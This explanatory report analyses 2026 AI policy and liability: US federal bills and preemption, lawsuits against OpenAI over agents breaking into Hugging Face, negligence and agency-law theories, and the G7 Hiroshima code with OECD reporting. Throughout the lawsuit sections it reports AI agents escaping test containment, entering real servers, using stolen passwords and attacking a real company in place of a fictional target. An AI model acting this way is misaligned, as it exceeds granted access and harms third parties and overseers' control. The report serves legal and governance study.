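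Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

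Requiring a court order has a reasonable purpose, because an administration could misuse a blocking power against a company it disliked. Hashim thinks the draft reflects how the executive branch treated Anthropic. But a full court case seems too slow for a danger that is supposed to be imminent. The FRONTIER Act is a better compromise. It lets the government act first, then gives the company an expedited hearing and, once an order is final, access to a court.

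The draft's weak oversight of evaluators is a more serious problem. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The draft has some advantages over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. The containment provisions are particularly relevant to this year's break-ins.

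An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it (also reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Whether federal law should override the states

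Supporters of preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, want one set of rules for companies that sell the same model across the country. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes the FRONTIER Act as a "single, clear national standard". In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to challenge state laws and warned against "50 discordant" state standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A federal regulator could also combine incident reports with classified information that no state has.

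So far, though, the state laws do not conflict much. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to both. The California and New York laws also let officials accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of the state's own, as the law firm Davis Polk notes for New York. If they do, a company could avoid duplicate reports without Congress overriding the state laws.

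Opponents worry most about what happens if a federal law is too weak. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act meets that test fairly well on incident reports and audits because its duties are stricter than California's. Anthropic's draft meets it poorly because it would remove state duties while preventing the regulator from improving the federal ones.

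Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI systems, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal rules. But the bill bars "new substantive obligations", and it is unclear whether "new" covers duties already in force. The sponsors evidently think it does, because their summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets.

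The bill could end state duties before their federal replacements begin. It doesn't delay preemption, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year before their first audit. If the bill became law unchanged on 1 March 2027, California's reporting duty could end that day, while the federal channel might not open until 28 August. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

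## The class action against OpenAI: who is liable in the US when an agent breaks in

Congress has not settled who is liable when an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, so US courts have to apply state and federal laws that mostly predate agents. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

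LASST is suing OpenAI on its own behalf. It wants an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), not damages for a group of victims, so Duball seems to be mistaken in calling the suit a class action. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". No court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

### Who is suing

Hugging Face has not sued, although LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it is the "obvious potential plaintiff". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Whitmer attributed this to unspecified "structural reasons". California's computer-crime statute lets the owner of a computer or data sue for losses. LASST does not own the computers or data involved, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law.

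To use that law, LASST must show that the practice cost it money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could rely on staff time diverted in response to an insurer's practices to meet this requirement, so LASST's argument is serious. But OpenAI can reply that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's ordinary work. The court could dismiss the case on this point without deciding whether the breach was unlawful.

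Two more suits followed in the same court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse five developers of letting their agents run out of control. Their examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police. Four days later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on behalf of the state. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, not the breach, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes.

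| Plaintiff and date | Defendants | Main legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, among others | Damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation |
| LASST, 29 September | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on the computer-crime statute | An injunction |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | An injunction |
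| California, 16 November | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | An injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |

The penalty in California's lawsuit depends heavily on what counts as a violation. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalty would be $200,000 if 80 of those incidents counted as violations, but $250 million if each of 100,000 customers who had seen a misleading promise counted as one.

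### Unauthorised access and intent

California's computer-crime statute prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing somebody else to access it. The agents had no permission to use Hugging Face's servers. It is much harder to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the law does not treat software as having a state of mind, and OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack only targets inside the test.

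LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, so carelessness is not enough.

The dates help LASST, which says the agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. A manager who knew agents had escaped and chose not to ask whether they could do it again would come close to wilful blindness. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the agents had done. If that is true, they were probably careless rather than wilfully blind.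 Even a manager who expected the agents to reach the internet may not have expected them to enter anyone's servers.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 that added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under this law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Duball attributes this rule to SB 53, but LASST's complaint cites AB 316.

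AB 316 removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove the claim, and the law expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. It may still argue that LASST has not proved a knowing violation because nobody at the company knew about the attack. In practice these arguments are close to each other, and the court will have to distinguish between them.

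Even if LASST wins, the injunction it wants may not change much. One part would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. After another break-in, OpenAI could again argue that it did not act knowingly. An order requiring OpenAI to have outsiders check that test environments have no route to the internet would be easier to enforce.

### Why the federal hacking law fits agents badly

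The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 generally applies only to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a closed environment, so the reasoning in Morris's case does not easily extend to the company.

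The break-in by Claude Opus 4.7 is a closer case, because Anthropic's test told the model to attack a company. But the company was supposed to be fictional, and the model attacked a real one with the same name. It is not obvious that an intention to enter a fictional company's computers counts as an intention to enter a real one's.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, though they must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could probably meet that threshold. However, the act bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, and a developer could describe a badly contained agent in those terms. AB 316 would not help victims here, because a state law cannot change what they must prove under a federal one.

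The CFAA would fit better if a company learned that its agents regularly escaped from a test and the company then reran the test unchanged. At some point a court could infer that the company intended a result it was practically certain to cause.

### Negligence and the warnings from staff

A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. None of the three San Francisco suits is a negligence suit, but Hugging Face or another victim could bring one. The plaintiff would have to show, among other things, that the loss was foreseeable.

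The evidence that the attack was foreseeable looks strong. It includes the signs in May and company emails seen by the *New York Times*. According to Duball, the emails show that executives called for faster model testing, which did not get the appropriate or enhanced security checks. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and test environment. These are allegations, and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court.

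OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Courts consider industry practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care, but they are not bound by it. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had them. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, each also had reason to expect it.

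American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra week of testing the containment would have cost $500,000 and reduced the chance of a $20 million break-in from 6% to 1%. The testing would have reduced the expected loss by $1 million (5% of $20 million), which is more than it cost, so by this comparison skipping it would have been negligent.

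The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. In California, a negligence claim usually covers financial losses only if somebody was hurt or property was damaged. Hugging Face's main losses were probably the time it spent investigating the break-in and replacing stolen credentials. It would have a better argument for property damage if the agents had destroyed its customers' datasets. People whose personal details leaked face a similar problem. Bonta alleges that in other incidents OpenAI's agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees could bring a true class action, but many of them may have no loss to show yet.

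The state's nuisance claim avoids this obstacle. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and a court can order the defendant to remove the danger before it harms anyone else. California won a nuisance case against paint companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can object that each break-in harmed a particular organisation, not the public as a whole. The state's claim that OpenAI misled people may be simpler to prove, because it depends on whether OpenAI's testing matched its promises, not on what the agents or their supervisors intended.

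### Whether a model under test is a product

Like European law, US law can impose strict liability for a defective product on the market, but US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. Florida's strict liability claim against OpenAI also concerns a service that consumers use.

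A product liability claim over the breach would probably fail because OpenAI never supplied IM1 to customers and was running its own copy of GPT-5.6 Sol in a test. Product liability also excludes most purely financial losses. Hugging Face's lack of a contract with OpenAI would not matter, since bystanders can also sue over defective products.

A better comparison may be with blasting. US law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, whether or not the company sells anything. Running hundreds of skilled hacking agents with their safeguards off somewhat resembles such an activity. But the rule is meant for physical harm from activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. OpenAI could argue that proper containment would have prevented the breach, although that argument would weaken its defense in a negligence case.

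### How agency law treats software

Under agency law, which covers people acting on behalf of others, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face breach without proof of fault, because the agents broke in to do better on the task OpenAI had given them. Similarly, a delivery driver who speeds to finish a round on time is still acting in the course of their work.

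*Governing AI Agents* proposes borrowing from agency law, but courts do not currently treat software as a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of US case law, describes a computer program as a tool of the person using it. A program cannot agree to act for anyone, owe loyalty or pay damages. Calling software an "agent" therefore has no legal effect, and a victim must normally prove that a person or company was itself at fault. Oddly, a company could be liable, through its contractor, if the contractor's employee broke into a server, even if the contractor had been careful, but not if the company's own software did the same thing.

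The law is clearer about contracts. Under the electronic transactions laws of nearly every state, a program can make a binding contract for its user, even if nobody reviewed the deal. So a travel-booking program that bought the wrong ticket could bind its user to the purchase, subject to the rules on mistakes.

A software vendor can also be an agent in the ordinary sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tool, because they had allegedly handed over part of their hiring decisions to it. That reasoning could apply to the recruitment agent in the earlier examples, but the legal agent would be the company rather than its program.

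### When three companies share the blame

Suppose an American retailer asks an AI recruitment agent to find more welders. A software firm runs the agent, which it built on an AI laboratory's model. The agent finds a leaked password, uses it to enter a trade union's server and corrupts the union's membership database, which costs $1 million to rebuild.

The retailer did not know or expect that the agent would use a stolen password. The software firm gave the agent unrestricted web access, and the laboratory had seen the model misuse passwords in tests but had not warned customers. If a California court treated the loss as property damage and found all three negligent, it might assign 50% of the fault to the firm, 30% to the laboratory and 20% to the retailer. The union could still collect the full $1 million from any of them, because liability for economic losses is joint in California. If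 the software firm were bankrupt, the other two would split its share in proportion to their own, so the laboratory would pay $600,000 in total and the retailer $400,000.

Contracts between the companies can change who ultimately pays. Suppose the union collects everything from the software firm, which then asks the laboratory for its $300,000 share. If their contract caps the laboratory's liability at the past year's fees of $60,000, the firm bears the other $240,000. The firm may recover nothing if it also signed an indemnity, a promise to cover the laboratory's losses from claims about the firm's product. These terms do not bind the union, which never agreed to them. California does not let companies limit their liability for wilful injury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025.

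A start-up that indemnifies a frontier laboratory against losses from a serious break-in may be unable to pay, and its insurance may exclude those losses. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for proof of insurance and a higher liability cap.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws might apply, according to a Reuters report cited by Duball. It also said that autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm", because mistakes, misalignment or security failures could have real-world consequences.

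Anthropic's warning to investors that misaligned agents might cause harm could help a future victim, because the company would struggle to convince a jury that such harm was unforeseeable. The warning does not show that Anthropic expected to lose a lawsuit, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against investors who later lose money.

### Should careful developers pay too?

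Strict liability would make a developer pay for the damage it causes to others, even when it had taken reasonable care. Suppose a hacking test is worth $3 million to a laboratory but, even with reasonable precautions, has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage to outsiders. A careful laboratory would run the test under negligence law, because outsiders would bear the expected loss of $5 million. Under strict liability, it would have to find a safer design or give up the test. Victims would also no longer need to prove what a laboratory's managers knew, which is the weakest part of LASST's case.

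The same example shows how strict liability could discourage useful research. If the test would reveal a danger that could cost the public $20 million after release, society would want the laboratory to run it, but the laboratory would not because it gains only $3 million. Developers run dangerous capability tests partly to make their products safer, so holding them liable for every accident could lead them to test less and discover dangers only after customers are using the products.

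Causation can also be hard to prove. Several agents from different companies might exploit the same weakness, or a criminal might use a password months after an agent had posted it. It would be unfair to hold a developer liable for later losses without evidence connecting them to its agent. But the developer usually has the best records of the break-in itself, so a court could require it to produce them and hold it liable if they were missing.

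Strict liability for the direct costs of unauthorised entry, with compulsory insurance up to a fixed amount, therefore seems more workable than strict liability for all the harm an agent might cause. Legislators could exempt small non-commercial projects that meet basic containment rules, so that universities can continue their research. They would have to define the exemption carefully, because OpenAI also calls IM1 a "research prototype".

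## The G7 Hiroshima Process: a voluntary code and public reports

On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders announced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (National Law Review, *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct*, 2023). Neither is legally binding. The code turns the principles into eleven "actions" and explains each in more detail.

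The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is meant for use while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Each country may apply it in its own way. G7 leaders promised to review the code as the technology changed, but its eleven actions appear unchanged.

### What developers are supposed to do

Six of the actions concern testing, incidents or model security. The others cover watermarking, safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and data and copyright protection.

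| Action | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Use both internal and independent external tests at several points, especially before release, and reduce the risks they reveal |
| 2. Monitoring | Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and keep records of reported incidents |
| 3. Public reports | Publish a report on each significant new release, including its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests |
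| 4. Information sharing | Share information about incidents, security risks and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments, researchers and the public |
| 5. Risk management | Adopt, publish and regularly update policies for managing risk, and train staff to follow them |
| 6. Security | Protect models, servers and data against both outsiders and insiders |

The G7 code is much less detailed than the EU's Code of Practice, which covers many of the same topics. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no authority to receive the report. It also doesn't define an independent tester or specify what test result should stop a release. The phrase "as appropriate" appears often. A developer that waited six months after a break-in and then told one other company could plausibly claim to have followed the fourth action.

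The G7 code is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because developers should apply it at every stage, including design and development, whether or not a model ever reaches the market. It therefore covers IM1, OpenAI's internal research model. The fourth action also includes "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", so a developer should share some warnings, such as the agents' posts on DseWiki, even if nobody has been harmed. If the code were law, there would be hardly any dispute about whether a model had been placed on the market or whether harm had occurred, which are two of the main disputes about the AI Act.

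The code has no rule on who pays for harm. It calls on organisations to comply with applicable law, so victims have only the legal claims they already had.

### How far the drafters foresaw agents

Several of the risks that developers should test for under the code apply to agents, although the word "agent" does not appear in it. One is the risk to health and safety from "the effects of system interaction and tool use", including "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure". Another is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Developers should also consider whether one event could start a chain reaction that affects a whole city or field of activity.

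This was fairly far-sighted for October 2023, when most people used language models only as chatbots. The drafters saw that a model's tools could matter as much as its answers, but they seem to have imagined physical accidents, such as a system interfering with a power grid, more than an agent deleting someone's files or logging in with a stolen password.

The code's passage on hacking covers how a system can "enable" people to find and exploit weaknesses. That fits a criminal using a capable model better than a model that attacks a company unprompted during a test. The code also mentions attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards, but the OECD uses that term for people and organisations, not software.

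The code also doesn't specifically cover an agent's permissions, how agents should identify themselves, or how several agents work together. Its provision most relevant to this year's break-ins is the call for testing in "secure environments". That phrase blurs a distinction that proved very important, since it could mean keeping intruders out or keeping the model in.

### Thirty-nine questions and no check on the answers

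The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor whether companies follow the code. The OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025 (OECD, 2025). Any eligible organisation can fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers in full on oecd.ai.

To be eligible for the reporting framework, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or in another place that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Brookings Institution, 2026). This excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process through its "Friends Group", including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

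The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, nearly all open-ended. Companies must say whether and how they use independent outside experts to assess risks, and whether they share information about incidents with others or with the public. No question requires a company to count its incidents, describe the worst one or say how quickly it told the people affected. There are no questions about agents or compensation for victims.

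The company confirms that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

The OECD lists participants under a "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process) and, as a mild sanction, may remove an organisation that gave false information, acted inconsistently with its report or went more than a year without filing a new one. Nobody checks the answers, so the OECD would usually have to learn of a false one from a journalist, a whistleblower or a court case. The yearly deadline also seems loosely enforced. OpenAI filed in April 2025 and next in the third quarter of 2026, at least 14 months later, and it is still on the OECD's list of reports.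 Companies may have been waiting for the revised questionnaire.

### The first round

Accounts of the first round give different totals because reports kept arriving. The OECD had 19 by the end of April 2025, analysed 20 in September and had 25 by the end of the year. Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 that had arrived by late November. Japanese organisations had filed nine of these and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had a single report each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a Korean preparatory school.

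The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, describes a wide range of practices. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms focused on risks to society as a whole, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed this information in contracts. An earlier OECD post, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, reports that some organisations used outside audits or expert panels to validate their risk management.

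These findings show what companies say they do. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were too general to verify, and that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A customer comparing two suppliers might find that their reports had almost nothing in common.

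Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study is still quite critical of large developers. It observes that companies under intense public scrutiny may say less than small ones, even though they have the resources to answer in detail, and may refer readers to documents they control.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers compared

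OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports on 15 April 2025. These reports are a useful test because the incidents of 2026 showed what an outsider would have wanted to know. The table compares OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | More than 100 outside testers, with backgrounds in 29 countries, had access to versions of GPT-4o over several months | A reference to the "Transparency Hub" on its own website |
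| Independent experts | The US and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research, with some findings published alongside the models | A reference to the same part of the Hub |
| Use of incident reports to identify risks | Yes | Yes |
| Ways for outsiders to report problems | A feedback form, a policy for reporting security weaknesses, and rewards for finding them | A reference to another part of the Hub |

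OpenAI's report is more informative. It names the testers, so anyone can look up what METR or Apollo Research found. But it omits how long METR had to test the model, whether OpenAI withheld any version of it, and whether a finding ever delayed a release. The part on incidents lists ways to contact the company, but not how many people used them or what happened next.

Anthropic's report mostly refers readers to other pages. The Hub describes, for example, how Anthropic uses internal and external testers to look for deception and for ways around a model's safeguards. But a company can rewrite its website at any time, and a reader in 2026 cannot easily tell what the page contained when Anthropic filed its report. One of the few direct answers, on incidents, is that Anthropic had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, weaknesses and new capabilities with other members of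 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In its answer about secure testing, OpenAI describes environments with restricted access, logs and monitoring, partly to avoid "leakage or unintended exposure". These measures mainly control who can access the environments, and OpenAI does not explain in this answer what would stop a model from getting out, which is how the Hugging Face breach began 15 months later.

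OpenAI also wrote that it evaluated advanced agents in real time, with "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". That may have been true of the agents it was selling at the time, but nobody outside the company could tell which agents the sentence covered or how often the monitoring failed. The breach does not prove that OpenAI's answer was false, but an answer this general would be hard to disprove.

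### The 2026 revision

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. Respondents now say whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and focus on the questions for that role. The supermarket chain and the software firm from the earlier examples could therefore each file a report on the recruitment agent that suits their role. The new version also includes lists of answers to tick.

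Checkboxes make reports easier to compare and much quicker to complete, which matters because the OECD wants more small companies to take part. They also make it easier for companies to disclose very little. Two laboratories could both tick a box for outside testing even if one had given METR three months with its model and the other had hired a consultant for a day.

The OECD says the new version keeps pace with technologies including agentic AI, as participants in the first round had requested. In February, the OECD had also published a working paper that tries to define agentic AI and distinguish it from individual agents, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Shared definitions would help because the EU has no legal definition of an agent, but they would not by themselves require companies to disclose anything.

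More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version. By 19 November the OECD's public list showed 35 reports for 2026. Ten came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. France had none in the first round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again. Mistral AI had pledged a report but was not on the list. Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which all signed the White House accord in September, do not appear to have reported in either year, and neither does any Chinese developer.

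Only five of the 35 reports came from organisations based outside the G7 countries: two from South Korea and one each from India, Luxembourg and Romania. Five of the 25 reports in 2025 also came from outside the G7, so all of the growth came from organisations based in the G7.

### What the G7 decided in 2026

Canada continued work on the reporting framework during its G7 presidency in 2025, and France took over in 2026. The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and issued a declaration that commended the revised framework and promised talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They named design flaws, weak cybersecurity and criminal misuse as sources of risk, but did not mention loss of control.

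The ministers mention agents once in the declaration, in the section on energy and natural resources, where they "note the efforts" behind a French policy paper on how people deploy and adopt agentic AI. They draw no conclusions from it about safety, incidents or liability.

At their meeting in Evian from 15 to 17 June, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier models, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information (*Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth*, 2026). The statement places no duty on developers. The heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a working session on access to frontier models and on threats to national security, according to the G7 Research Group. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders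 also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

Both meetings took place before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, which partly explains why participants paid so little attention to agents. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027. Since President Trump opposes new AI safety legislation, a binding G7 agreement seems very unlikely that year. The G7 seems more likely to agree to copy parts of the September accord, such as outside audits of safety controls.

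### A common form for AI incidents

A company's Hiroshima report describes its general practices. The OECD has a separate project on reporting individual incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing a single event. Governments can adopt the framework and adapt it to their own laws.

It builds on definitions the OECD proposed earlier. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD's definition covers almost the same kinds of harm as the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the Act sets a higher threshold for most of them. If files count as property, the loss of the applicant's photographs could therefore be an incident under the OECD's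 definition without being serious enough for the Act. The OECD's definition also mentions development, so it fits accidents during testing better.

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for a danger that has not yet caused harm. The wiki episode was probably closer to a hazard than to an incident. EU law imposes no duty to report hazards by themselves, but a government that wanted one could start from the OECD's definition.

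When the European Commission consulted on its draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, one of its stated aims was to align with the OECD's framework. A company in the EU must still apply the AI Act's definition and deadlines, and filling in the OECD's 29 criteria would not fulfil that duty. Alignment could help later if regulators in Brussels, Tokyo and Washington described incidents in the same way and could see that the same model had failed in all three places.

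### Is the process worth having?

The best argument for the Hiroshima Process is that it gives very different legal systems some common terms. The EU regulates AI by statute, while the US federal government relies mostly on agreements. Both accept that developers should test models with outside help, monitor them after release and share information about incidents. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the 2023 package "a promising signal of international alignment". The Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026, and most of them have no comparable law.

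Companies also benefit from filling in the questionnaire. Several told the OECD that it had clarified who was responsible for what and had made their technical, legal and executive staff talk to each other. This helps a firm with little or no risk management, but probably helps a frontier laboratory only slightly.

The G7 and EU frameworks share vocabulary, but filing a G7 report does not count as compliance with EU rules. The OECD warns participants that a report "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", though a company can reuse its text in Brussels. EU rules may also influence the G7 reports more than the reports influence EU rules. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that companies' answers emphasise EU legislation as a source of their approach to AI governance.

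The lack of verification is the most serious weakness, because readers cannot tell a careful report from a careless one. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits to ten incidents may be safer than one that admits to none. But companies with poor practices also benefit when nobody compares the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which each report could state which parts an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was, and what the auditor found. The six companies that promised the White House they would appoint auditors by the end of December could include this information in their next reports.

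A company also loses little by not taking part. Governments could change that without a treaty by giving some weight to good reports when they buy AI, as Bogen and colleagues also recommend. In the United States, the FTC could in principle treat a false answer on the OECD questionnaire as deception, but its case would be weak because few consumers read these questionnaires. Even specialists often know little about the framework. About half of the 110 respondents to the Brookings survey, who were recruited partly through professional mailing lists, had heard of it but did not know it in detail.

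The next revision could cover agents better by asking how many times in the past year a company's agents entered an outside system without permission, and how long the company took to tell the system's owner. OpenAI has already given California's attorney general a count of the times it lost control of its agents during testing, so at least one developer keeps similar figures.
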